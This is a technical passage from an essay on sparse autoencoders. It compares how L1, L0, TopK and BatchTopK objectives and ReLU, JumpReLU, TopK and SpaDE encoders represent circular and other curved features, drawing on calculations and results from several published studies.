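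The loss can therefore fall by a larger fraction under L0 than under L1. Going from four atoms to a very fine tiling lowers the L1 loss by about a fifth at the usual small sparsity penalties, while it lowers the L0 loss by close to half, from nearly $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$.

Under an L0 penalty, reconstruction can get worse as atoms are added. At $\lambda=0.1$ the average squared error is 0.014 with 4 atoms and 0.032 with 10, because more of the circle is encoded by a single latent, which incurs a smaller penalty. The error drops back to 0.013 with 16 atoms. A wider L0 dictionary may therefore have fewer active latents and a higher error on a circular feature than a narrower one trained with the same $\lambda$. Under L1, the error falls as atoms are added.

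L0 also penalizes dilution much more than L1 does. Six overlapping latents active at one point add $6\lambda$ to the loss when one or two would be enough, and splitting an activation between two identical atoms doubles its penalty.

Like L1, L0 favours merging two features that always occur together. The L0 penalty is $2\lambda$ with an atom for each feature and $\lambda$ with one combined atom, a 50% saving compared with 29% under L1. The per-circle costs above therefore again assume that different features usually occur apart.

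### Tiling as the expected result of a flat prior

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general claim. SAEs trained on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, use a separate atom for each slice of curve orientation, dividing up the range much as the curve-detecting neurons in such networks do. The paper calls this the predicted optimum when an unstructured sparsity prior is applied to a curved feature, and refers to its Appendix F, which contains a proof about a different penalty followed by a short argument about tiling.

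The proof assumes that each activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few features plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that each feature lies in its own flat subspace of dimension $b$. The dictionary is known and gives each feature a group of $b$ perpendicular atoms. Each feature is present with small probability $q$, independently of the others. When a feature is present, its $b$ coordinates are uniformly distributed over a ball of volume $V$. The task is to find the most probable code for $x$.

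An absent feature contributes $\log(1-q)$ to the log-probability of a code. A present one contributes $\log q-\log V$, the same wherever in the ball it lies. Each present feature therefore lowers the total by a constant, and the noise contributes the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. After multiplying by $\sigma^2$, the most probable code is the one that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2+\mu\cdot(\text{number of active groups}),\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\log\frac{(1-q)V}{q}.$$

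Because of the factor ½, the penalty $\mu$ corresponds to $\lambda=2\mu$ in the circle calculation. It applies once per active group, and movement within the group adds nothing. The exact value of $\mu$ means little because the formula compares a probability with a density, so the value depends on the unit of length, though the form of the penalty does not. With groups of size one, it becomes an ordinary L0 penalty on latents that may take either sign, which is the flat or unstructured prior in the claim.

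A flat L0 penalty counts every active latent equally, so a code that represents the feature faithfully incurs the penalty $b$ times. A code can reduce the penalty by approximating a neighbourhood of the feature with one direction. As the sparsity budget tightens, the best code under this penalty covers the feature with many single atoms, one per region. Fel and colleagues do not prove this step.

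For the circle, $b=2$, so the faithful code has a loss of $2\lambda$, while a single direction has a loss of $\lambda+\sin^2\varphi$. With eight atoms, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the share of the circle that uses one atom from 26% to 82%, so a higher penalty does push the code towards tiling. The incentive to tile should be larger for the curve feature in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues recovered it with a model that applies its penalty per group, and found that 89% of its variance lies in three circular components. A faithful flat code for those components would need up to six active latents.

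The calculation also adds conditions that the appendix leaves out. The appendix's proof holds the dictionary fixed, but tiling is a choice of dictionary that depends on the width. A circle with four atoms is still mostly represented by the two-latent code when the penalty per active latent is low, however curved the circle is. A tighter sparsity budget favors single atoms but reduces the number of regions, from 31 to 10 in the example above, so the tiling has "many" atoms only in comparison with the dense code.

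Extra atoms can also lower the loss when the feature isn't curved. The prior in the proof spreads each feature's coordinates over a whole ball, which for $b=2$ is a flat disc. On an evenly filled disc of radius 1, at $\lambda=0.1$, the best codes have an average loss of 0.147 with four atoms and 0.095 with an unlimited number, a reduction of 35%, compared with 42% for the circle alone. Extra atoms help because the feature points in many directions, which is true of both the disc and its edge.

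Two of the phenomena that Fel and colleagues attribute to the flat prior do not follow from it. One is the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B. The best L0 code for a finely tiled circle activates one latent per point, and heavy overlap increases the penalty. In Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic experiments with TopK SAEs, dilution appeared only when the limit on active latents was loose. The other is the tiling by InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons. No dictionary with an L0 penalty produced those neurons, so their tiling needs another explanation.

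## Costing the circle under a fixed number of active latents

A TopK SAE lets each input use $k$ latents and minimizes reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. An extra atom on the circle therefore helps only if it lowers that error. Whether it does depends on how many of the $k$ latents are free to describe the circle.

### A budget instead of a price

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on images, keeping only the $k$ highest hidden values and setting the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied the same rule to language models. The rule was attractive because it avoids shrinkage and sets the number of active latents directly, whereas under L1 a researcher has to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired sparsity. Training also uses a small auxiliary loss, which trains latents that have stopped firing to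 reconstruct the remaining error.

Giving every input the same $k$ is rigid, because some inputs contain more features than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. In a batch of 4,096 inputs, the SAE keeps the $4{,}096\times k$ largest latent activations, however they are spread across the inputs. In one trained SAE, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. With an average of 32 active latents per input, BatchTopK reconstructed GPT-2 small's activations better than TopK did.

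After training there is no batch to rank activations against, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a single threshold $\theta$ for all latents, which makes the model a JumpReLU SAE. They set $\theta$ by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch. By the rule for a latent acting alone, this threshold corresponds to an L0 penalty of $\theta^2$ per active latent.

### One circle

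Suppose first that the circle is the only feature. With $k=2$, three evenly spaced atoms reconstruct every point exactly, as does any arrangement in which every gap between neighbouring atoms is less than 180 degrees. Adding more atoms therefore cannot reduce the error, but the loss does not favour a small dictionary either. A trained SAE could end up with any number of atoms on the circle, depending on where training started.

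With $k=1$, only the nearest atom is active, so the error is the one-latent error from the L0 calculation. It averages 0.182 with 4 atoms, 0.050 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. Adding atoms is now the only way to reduce the loss.

By the same reasoning, a curved feature with embedding dimension $K$ needs up to $K$ active latents for an exact code, and $K+1$ well-placed atoms are enough to supply them. TopK therefore favors tiling only when fewer than $K$ latents are available. $K$ is two for a circle and nine for the four-period number helix.

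*Priors in Time* (2025) proves a related but weaker result. If the budget is smaller than the intrinsic dimension of the data and the error is low, then some nearby points must have different sets of active latents. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, so the result would apply only to a budget of zero. But a budget of one also forces the active latent to change around the circle, because a single atom reaches only one direction, so the embedding dimension is more useful here than the intrinsic dimension.

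### Two circles sharing a budget

An activation vector normally contains several features, which must share the $k$ active latents. Suppose every input contains a point from each of two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, with $n$ evenly spaced atoms on each circle.

With $k=4$, each circle can use two latents and the error is zero. With $k=2$, the best division is one latent each, since spending both on one circle would leave the other's whole squared length of 1 as error. With $k=3$, the spare latent should go to the circle whose point lies farther from its nearest atom. The error that remains comes from the other circle and averages

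$$\frac12\left[1-\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}\right)^2\right]\approx\frac{\pi^2}{6n^2},$$

about a quarter of the error at $k=2$. The figures below are direct calculations with the best possible latents, not results from trained SAEs.

| Atoms on each circle | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | BatchTopK, 3 on average | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.363 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0 |
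| 16 | 0.026 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.011 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0 |

At $k=3$, only one circle can use the spare latent. Suppose the point on the first circle is 10 degrees from its nearest atom and the point on the second is 20 degrees from its own. A second latent would remove an error of $\sin^2 10°=0.030$ on the first circle and $\sin^2 20°=0.117$ on the second, so the spare latent should go to the second. An L0 penalty with any $\lambda$ between 0.030 and 0.117 would lead to the same choice. For the first circle, the error that the latent could remove on the second therefore acts as an L0 penalty of 0.117.

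Under L0, $\lambda$ stays at the value the researcher chose, whereas with a fixed number of active latents, the effective penalty for each one varies between inputs and depends on how well the rest of the dictionary reconstructs the input. With 8 atoms on each circle, adding a third latent reduces the error by 0.075 on average, and a fourth reduces it by another 0.025. With 24 atoms on each, the third latent reduces it by only 0.0085. A wider dictionary therefore lowers the effective penalty, while allowing fewer active latents raises it.

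*Priors in Time* explains the difference using Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the loss would fall if a constraint were relaxed slightly. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the two-circle example, BatchTopK with an average of three latents can use four on inputs where both points are far from an atom and two where both are close. BatchTopK gives a point a second latent when it lies in the outer half of its gap, which halves the error again.

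*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that even a latent that describes its feature well can switch off because other latents outrank it, with no drop in the evidence for its own feature. On inputs with many strong features, a weak circle may therefore get only one latent, or none.

### Budgets that are too small

The two-circle figures assume that each atom lies in the plane of one circle. When very few latents can be active, atoms that combine positions on both circles give a much lower error. At $k=1$, 16 atoms divided between the circles leave an average error of 1.03, because the one active atom can represent only one circle. If each of the 16 atoms instead represents one of four positions on the first circle paired with one of four on the second, the error is 0.37.

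Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this kind of mixing in trained SAEs. Their synthetic data had 50 features, each a single direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 11 present at once. The features were correlated, so some tended to occur together and others to exclude one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 11 active latents per input recovered all 50 features. With an average of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the true features and the same limit on active latents.

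In a smaller version with an average of two features present, training moved away from the correct solution even when it started there and the budget was lowered only to 1.8. A dictionary that learned mixtures at a tight budget did not fully recover when the budget was later raised to the right value, although one that started with too large a budget did recover when it was lowered to that value.

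Those experiments had a correct number of active latents because each feature was one direction. A circle has no single correct number, since a fine tiling uses one active latent and an exact code uses two.

### When a compact group must capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, an SAE must capture a manifold, meaning that a dense code of at most $K$ atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a small error.

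- The dictionary contains $K$ atoms that span exactly the manifold's subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary overlap much. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two, then $\mu<1/(2K-1)$.
- The SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

An idealised encoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The constant of proportionality grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches $1/(2K-1)$.

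The proof relies mainly on the condition on overlap, which guarantees, by a classical result on sparse codes, that any $2K$ atoms are linearly independent. If a point had two different exact codes, each with at most $K$ active atoms, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2K$ atoms that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. The $K$ atoms that span the subspace provide one such code, so there can be no other. The proof extends this to codes with a small error by bounding the activation of atoms outside the group.

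For a circle, $K=2$ and the overlap must be below 1/3, so the lines through any two atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Only two lines in a plane can be that far apart, so a third atom in the circle's plane breaks the condition. Neighbouring atoms in an eight-atom tiling have a cosine of 0.71, which is above the limit. The theorem therefore assumes a dictionary that does not tile the circle. It shows that such a dictionary leads to a compact code, but not that training will find that dictionary.

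The theorem also fits non-negative latents poorly, because its proof allows coefficients of either sign. The opposite atoms of the four-latent dense code overlap completely, so they violate the theorem's condition. A code for a circle centred on the origin can therefore meet the condition only with a bias shift like the one Engels and colleagues' two-latent SAE learned.

The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom best aligned with the point, fits it, then repeats the process on what remains. A TopK encoder instead computes all its scores at once with a single linear layer, and the theorem does not show whether those scores rank the right atoms highest. Bhalla and colleagues call the difference between the two procedures the amortisation gap.

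### Forty-eight manifolds in one dictionary

To see what TopK SAEs learn in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built data from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each type, 48 manifolds in total, then centred them, scaled them to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million such points, at nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25. Their training loss used absolute errors, while the calculations above use squared errors.

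Their main score measures how much of a manifold's variance the SAE's code still explains when they keep only as many atoms as the manifold has embedding dimensions. They choose the atoms one at a time, each time adding the one that explains the most remaining variance. They also count the atoms that fire on a manifold and measure how widely each atom's active points spread over it.

The results fall into three regimes. At the lowest $k$, the SAE splits manifolds across unrelated groups of atoms, which is called shattering. The capture score peaks near $k=4$, where a compact set of atoms spans each subspace. At high $k$, dilution occurs, meaning that many redundant atoms fire on every point and each becomes less specific. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an informal account of the same work, describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and compact capture, although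 it occurs at a higher $k$ than either.

The evidence for the first regime is limited, since only one tested budget, $k=3$, is smaller than the number of active manifolds. At that budget, Bhalla and colleagues report that atoms are shared across different manifolds, which looks closer to the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found than to a tiling.

The location of the peak is harder to explain. The eight types have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so four active manifolds span about 10.5 dimensions, and an exact dense code would need about that many active latents. A budget of four active latents allows only one per manifold. That budget could still score highest of those tested, but it cannot fully encode four curved features.

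The maximum possible score is low for some manifolds. On a centred circle, two non-negative latents can explain at most three quarters of the variance, however well the SAE has learned the plane. Bhalla and colleagues partly account for this by also scoring up to two additional atoms.

A different measurement puts the compact regime at higher $k$. Bhalla and colleagues estimated which latents tend to fire together or exclude one another after removing the influence of all other latents. Latents from the same manifold formed clean groups at $k$ of about 8 to 16, weak groups below that range, and fragmented groups above it. The range includes the 10.5 latents that the geometry requires, so it is probably the better guide to where a dense code becomes possible.

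The theorem doesn't answer the question because it covers only one manifold at a time. It can't be applied to four active manifolds by treating them as one subspace of about 10.5 dimensions, because that would require overlaps below 0.05. Another classical bound shows that 512 atoms in 128 dimensions can't all have overlaps below 0.077.

The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model. Its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they could just fit into 128 dimensions without sharing any. The dictionary was also large enough for a dense code of every manifold, which would take 252 latents, a positive and a negative one for each dimension.

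### Why a looser budget does not help

On the single circle, a budget of two active latents is enough for an exact code, and raising it changes nothing. In the benchmark, however, generous budgets led to dilution rather than the dense code.

TopK limits the number of active latents but does not reward using fewer. Once $k$ exceeds the embedding dimension, many different codes can reconstruct the same points. For example, suppose 24 atoms are spaced evenly around a circle, and each latent equals one sixth of the projection of $x$ onto its atom, or zero if the projection is negative. Twelve latents are active at almost every point, each latent fires on half the circle, and the reconstruction is exact. A linear layer followed by a ReLU can compute this code, just as it can compute the four-latent dense code. At $k=12$ both codes have zero loss, so the loss does not favor the four-latent code,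 whereas an L0 penalty would.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, make the same criticism of TopK, that its objective constrains the code only as much as accurate reconstruction requires. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on image embeddings from three vision models and scored each latent by the similarity of the images that activate it. For a supervised vision transformer on ImageNet, the average score fell from 0.346 at $k=32$ to 0.155 at $k=128$. Adding a penalty on the latents that TopK had not selected raised the score at $k=32$ to 0.474, while the share of variance explained rose only from 0.776 to 0.780. Two SAEs with the same budget and nearly the same error can therefore have quite different codes. These scores concern images in general and do not measure how the SAEs divide any particular manifold.

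The one-circle calculation omits two aspects of the benchmark. First, a trained encoder leaves some error on features that an exact code could reconstruct, so extra latents can still reduce the error, and redundant atoms are one way to do this. Second, features with different embedding dimensions share the same $k$. A line segment has an embedding dimension of 1 and a torus in this benchmark has 4, so the same $k$ may be generous for an input with four segments and too small for one with four tori. Fel and colleagues argue more generally that choosing which manifolds are present and locating a point on each of them should be regularised differently, whereas TopK limits both with a single $k$.

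Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect a similar conflict in a language model. On Gemma 2 2B, some latents looked cleaner in a BatchTopK SAE with a budget of 750 than in one with a budget of 200, while others looked more mixed. They suggest that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, although they infer this from the shape of a histogram rather than from known features.

### The three penalties compared

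The table summarizes the calculations for a circle of radius 1, assuming the best possible latents. "Crowded" means that the active features have more embedding dimensions in total than the budget allows active latents. The preferred numbers of atoms assume that each latent could instead lower the loss by a fixed amount elsewhere.

| Penalty | What an extra atom reduces | As the penalty tightens | As width grows |
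|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The activation sum | The preferred number of atoms grows as the cube root of $\lambda$, until a very heavy penalty removes the feature | The loss keeps falling, with about 95% of the saving reached at 16 atoms |
| L0 | The number of active latents, then the error once one latent serves each point | Filling the circle saves more but takes fewer atoms, about 31 at $\lambda=0.01$ and 10 at $\lambda=0.1$ | Each atom saves the same amount until the circle is full, then the saving shrinks as $1/n^3$ |
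| TopK, not crowded | Nothing beyond three atoms | No change until the budget becomes crowded | No reward for tiling, and none for a compact code |
| TopK, crowded | The error | The preferred number rises, by a factor of about 1.6 when the budget for two circles falls from 3 to 2 | The error falls as $1/n^2$, and the implied price of an active latent falls with it |

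## Checking whether the encoder can produce the cheap code

The losses calculated so far assume the best latents for every point, but an SAE's one-step encoder may be unable to compute them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes SAE training as two nested problems. The outer problem is to find atoms and codes with a low loss. The inner problem limits the codes to the set that the encoder can output, so a low-loss code outside this set has no effect on what the SAE learns.

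*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that when a code has more entries than the activation vector, no single linear layer followed by a nonlinearity can recover every sparse code. This is a worst-case result, and an encoder may still recover most of the codes that occur in practice, so we need a separate calculation for the circle.

### What a ReLU can do at one strength

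On the unit circle with $n$ atoms spaced evenly at intervals of $\gamma$, the exact two-neighbour code gives a latent the value $\sin(\gamma-\varphi)/\sin\gamma$ at an angle $\varphi$ to either side of its atom. This function has a sharp peak at the atom unless $\gamma$ is 90 degrees, when it equals $\cos\varphi$. A ReLU latent is a linear function of $x$ cut off at zero, so around the circle it follows a cosine, which has a rounded peak. With evenly spaced atoms, the encoder can therefore output the exact two-neighbour code only when there are four of them.

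With more atoms, the encoder can still confine each latent to an arc by using a negative bias. Let the encoder weights of latent $i$ point along its atom with length $s$, and let the bias be $-s\cos\alpha$. The latent's value is then

$$z_i=s\,\max(0,\ \cos\varphi-\cos\alpha),$$

which is above zero only within an angle $\alpha$ of the atom. When there are many atoms, sums over them become integrals. The reconstruction has length $\frac{ns}{2\pi}(\alpha-\sin\alpha\cos\alpha)$, and the latents add up to $\frac{ns}{2\pi}\cdot 2(\sin\alpha-\alpha\cos\alpha)$. Choosing $s$ so that the reconstruction has length 1 gives an activation sum of

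$$R(\alpha)=\frac{2(\sin\alpha-\alpha\cos\alpha)}{\alpha-\sin\alpha\cos\alpha}.$$

This is 1.273 at 90 degrees, where the bias is zero, and the four-latent dense code has the same value. It falls to 1.063 at 45 degrees and 1.007 at 15 degrees, and approaches the minimum of 1 as the arcs shrink. A ReLU encoder can therefore achieve the lower L1 of tiling, as long as it has enough atoms to cover the circle with narrow arcs.

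With a limited number of atoms, narrow arcs make the reconstruction uneven between atoms, so training has to balance the penalty against the reconstruction error. The table gives the lowest loss at $\lambda=0.1$ when all latents have the same shape. Like the formula, these figures are calculated directly and don't come from trained SAEs.

| Atoms | Loss with the best possible latents | Loss with a ReLU encoder | Best half-width of each arc |
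|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1224 | 0.1224 | 87° |
| 8 | 0.1026 | 0.1102 | 61° |
| 16 | 0.0987 | 0.1010 | 28° |
| 24 | 0.0980 | 0.0993 | 19° |

With eight atoms, the encoder gets only about 60% of the saving that the best latents would give, but with 24 it gets nearly all of it. Its latents then overlap slightly more, with about 2.5 active at a typical point instead of two.

Once the circle is full, a JumpReLU encoder can match the best L0 code exactly. If the encoder weights equal the atoms, the biases are zero and every threshold is $\cos(\pi/n)$, each latent fires only on the points nearest its atom. Its value is then $\cos\varphi$, the best value for a single latent. Before the circle is full, some points need the exact two-neighbour code, which the encoder cannot produce.

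### What changes when the strength varies

The encoder can produce these narrow arcs only if the radius is known in advance. In the 24-atom ReLU code, the encoder weights have a length of about 10, and a latent fires when the projection of $x$ onto its atom exceeds 0.946. If the feature is 6% weaker than expected, no latent fires. If it is 10% stronger, about four latents fire at each point, each with a much larger value than at the expected strength, and the reconstruction has a length of about 4.3 instead of 1.1.

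The problem comes from the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region on which it fires. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, this region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent fires on a point at radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$ from the atom when $r\cos\varphi$ exceeds some threshold $t$. To fire on any points at radius 0.5, it needs $t$ below 0.5. At radius 2 it then fires wherever $\cos\varphi$ exceeds 0.25, so its arc there is at least 151 degrees.

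Suppose a JumpReLU SAE gives each of eight latents its own arc at radius 0.5, so that one latent is active at each point. At radius 2, an average of 3.4 of these latents are active, more than the two that the dense code uses. Their combined reconstruction is also almost twice as long as it should be.

In a ReLU SAE with negative biases, the arcs widen as the feature gets stronger and the activations inside them also grow, so the length of the reconstruction grows faster than the feature's strength. With positive biases, the length grows more slowly than the strength. Mixing the two in equal amounts can give an exact code over a range of strengths, but its activation sum is higher than that of a code with no bias. For example, with thresholds of plus and minus half the strength, the sum is 1.44 times the strength.

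That leaves zero bias, where extra width doesn't lower the L1 penalty. Every latent fires on half the circle, whatever the strength, and the average activation sum is $4/\pi\approx1.273$ times the strength for any even number of evenly spread atoms from four upwards.

Training tolerates some error, so a biased encoder might still gain a little. For strengths spread uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and $\lambda=0.1$, it is possible to calculate how much:

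| Code | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Four latents, ReLU encoder | 0.1542 |
| Any number of latents, ReLU encoder | at least 0.1511 |
| Unlimited atoms, best possible latents | 0.1225 |

The middle figure uses the weighting function $g(r)=4.05-1.98\,r$. For any single ReLU latent, the activation, averaged over all angles and strengths, is at least the average of $g(r)$ times the length that the latent adds along $x$. A numerical check across a range of thresholds supports this inequality. Adding it up over all latents, and letting the error at each strength take its most favourable value, shows that the average loss is at least

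$$\lambda\,\frac{4}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[g(r)^2]=0.1511 .$$

Extra width can therefore lower a ReLU SAE's loss by at most 2% here, while the best possible latents would lower it by 21%.

### The plateau in trained SAEs

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of data. The first consisted of points on hollow spheres at distance 1 from the origin, and the second of points in every direction at distances between 0.5 and 2. They trained each SAE on a single synthetic feature for 12,000 steps, with 2,048 points per step, using the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. The ReLU SAEs used an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, weighted by the length of each atom.

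On the hollow spheres, the loss kept falling as the SAEs grew wider. On higher-dimensional spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the radius varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per embedding dimension. Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs probably learn the dense code, but they infer this from where the loss levels off.

The calculation for the circle predicts a plateau at four latents, as the experiment found. The calculation also extends to more dimensions. With zero bias, atoms spread evenly over all directions of a $K$-dimensional space have the same average activation sum as $2K$ latents along the axes, so using more than $2K$ latents gives no improvement.

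JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at about the same width, but the explanation for them is less complete. The lower bound above covers ReLU latents, which rise continuously from zero. A JumpReLU latent can jump straight to a positive value, so it has more ways to balance its reconstruction across strengths. The penalty in these runs was also effectively an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs with a true count penalty have not yet been tested on such data.

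Michaud and colleagues worried that SAEs might spend most of their latents on a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. They call the plateau "probably the strongest argument" against this, because they consider varying strength more realistic than a fixed radius. If intensity acts as scaling, as Anthropic proposed, then every feature that can be weakly or strongly present does vary in strength.

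### A cone can still be tiled

The argument for the plateau also relies on the assumption that the feature points in every direction of its subspace. This is true of a ring or a thick shell around the origin but not of a cone, and Engels and colleagues described the weekday representations as roughly a cone.

Suppose that the circle sits at a height $h$ above the origin, so that a point of strength $r$ is $r(\cos\theta,\sin\theta,h)$. The third coordinate could be the component that all weekdays share. It gives the encoder a reading of the strength. A latent whose weights point towards $\theta_i$ in the plane and slightly downwards along the third axis has the value

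$$s\,r\,\max(0,\ \cos\varphi-\cos\alpha)$$

without any bias. It fires on the same arc at every strength, and its value grows in proportion to $r$. In geometric terms, a flat boundary through the origin always cuts a centred circle in half, but it can slice a narrow sector off a cone.

With many evenly spaced atoms, each tilted upwards by the right amount, the activation sum is $r\sqrt{R(\alpha)^2+h^2}$. For $h=1$, this sum is 14.5% above the minimum for arcs with a half-width of 90 degrees and 3.2% above it for arcs with a half-width of 45 degrees. An L1 penalty of any strength therefore favors tiling a cone, and a ReLU encoder can produce this tiling.

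This makes the plateau less reassuring. A ReLU SAE benefits very little from extra latents on a ring with varying strength, but a feature with a large shared component may behave more like the hollow spheres. Michaud and colleagues did not train on cones, but they say they are unsure what happens when a manifold of low intrinsic dimension "ripples" through many other dimensions. That case is related because such a manifold also covers only a small part of the directions in its subspace. The four-period number helix is a possible example.

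### Encoders that compare latents with one another

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent turns on or off according to its own score alone. In a TopK encoder, only the $k$ latents with the highest scores fire, so each latent's receptive field also depends on the other latents' scores, which changes its shape. Doubling the strength of an input doubles every score, so the same $k$ latents fire. Hindupur and colleagues show that a TopK latent fires on a union of pyramid-shaped regions with their tips at the origin, or at the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input. In a plane these regions are wedges, so a TopK latent can select a fixed range of angles at any strength.

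On a single circle with $k=1$, a TopK encoder whose weights equal its atoms picks the nearest atom and gives it the best value, $r\cos\varphi$. The error is $r^2$ times the one-latent error on the unit circle, so it falls as $1/n^2$ at every strength $r$. TopK should therefore avoid the plateau when $k=1$.

With $k=2$, ideal latents give the same loss with few atoms or many, but a real encoder makes the loss slightly lower with four atoms than with a larger tiling. The encoder can produce an exact code at every strength with four atoms, but not with sixteen evenly spaced ones, because it again produces cosines where the exact code has sharp peaks. For a circle of radius 1, the average squared error is 0.034 with 8 atoms and 0.012 with 16, and the latter is barely below the 0.013 that one active latent leaves. All of this is a prediction, because Michaud and colleagues trained no TopK SAEs,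 and the TopK runs in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark, which did include a flat disc of varying radius, all had the same width.

BatchTopK probably does not share the advantage. After training, it uses one fixed threshold for all latents, so each latent fires on a half-space, as in a JumpReLU SAE.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the shapes on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one. The researchers scored each latent by how well its firing matched one cluster, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one.

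TopK did somewhat poorly on both, although its best latent picked out the outer cluster quite well. This result is little evidence about whether wedges can tile a circle, since the smallest budget was four latents and two are enough to reconstruct a plane. It does show that training may not find a clean receptive field even when the receptive field is flexible.

They also built an encoder called SpaDE, which gives each latent a learned point and activates the latents whose points are closest to the input. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters, though it sometimes split one cluster into several. On a ring, such an encoder would need latents to cover different strengths as well as different angles. Bhalla and colleagues find that when several manifolds are present at once, each learned point ends up representing a particular combination of positions on all of them, because SpaDE's latents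 must add up to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, their SpaDE model explained about 62% of the variance, whereas every TopK, JumpReLU and L1 model explained at least 84%.

| Encoder | Where a latent fires | On a centred circle of varying strength |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A half-space | On a wider arc as strength grows, or on half the circle if the threshold is zero |
| BatchTopK after training | A half-space | As for JumpReLU |
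| TopK | Wedges from a common corner | On the same arc at every strength |
| SpaDE | A region around a learned point | On a patch limited in both angle and strength |

Bhalla and colleagues looked for these shapes in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points in the three main dimensions of the weekday activations, passed them through each SAE, and coloured each point by its most active latent. The boundaries looked angular for TopK and flat for L1, as the theory predicts. They compared the shapes visually and did not report a measure of how well they match.

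### Separating the objective, the encoder and the optimiser

A trained SAE may fail to tile a manifold for three reasons. The loss may not reward tiling, the encoder may be unable to output a tiling code even if the loss rewards tiling, or training may have missed a better solution that the encoder could produce.

For ReLU SAEs on a ring, the calculations suggest that the encoder causes the plateau. Tiling would lower the loss at every strength of the L1 penalty, by 21% in the example above, so the objective cannot explain the plateau. Training need not have failed either, because no ReLU encoder could do much better than the four-latent code. The JumpReLU plateau could still be due to the optimiser. Starting training from several hand-built solutions, including tiled ones, would help to settle this. If the SAEs always return to a basis and end with a lower loss than they started with, the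 optimiser is not the cause.

The cause of the dilution in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to identify. Bhalla and colleagues used a straight-through window of 0.001 for JumpReLU, which suggests that they followed the original, slow-settling method. They also took most of their checkpoints after only two passes over the data. Some of the overlap between latents might have disappeared with longer training.

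A direct test would replace only the encoder and keep the same data, penalty and range of widths. For each point, an iterative solver would search for the latent values that minimise the loss with the current atoms, and gradient descent would then update the atoms. One standard solver for the L1 problem, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm, alternates between a small step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that shrinks every latent towards zero.

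On the ring with strengths between 0.5 and 2, the predicted loss with such a solver is 0.154 for 4 atoms, 0.129 for 8 and 0.124 for 16. With the ReLU encoder, the loss should never go below 0.151. If the loss with the solver keeps falling with more atoms, that would show that the encoder causes the plateau. If it stays at 0.154, either the calculation is wrong or the atoms failed to train.

The solver needs to be in place during training. Keeping a finished SAE's atoms and solving for better latents would take less compute, and would measure the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that this gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. But if the encoder caused the SAE to learn only a basis, a solver added after training would have no tiles in the dictionary to use.

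The closest published work uses matching pursuit, a simpler form of the step-by-step procedure in the proof by Bhalla and colleagues. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an encoder by running matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates that, after each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and that it keeps shrinking as long as some atom still overlaps with it.

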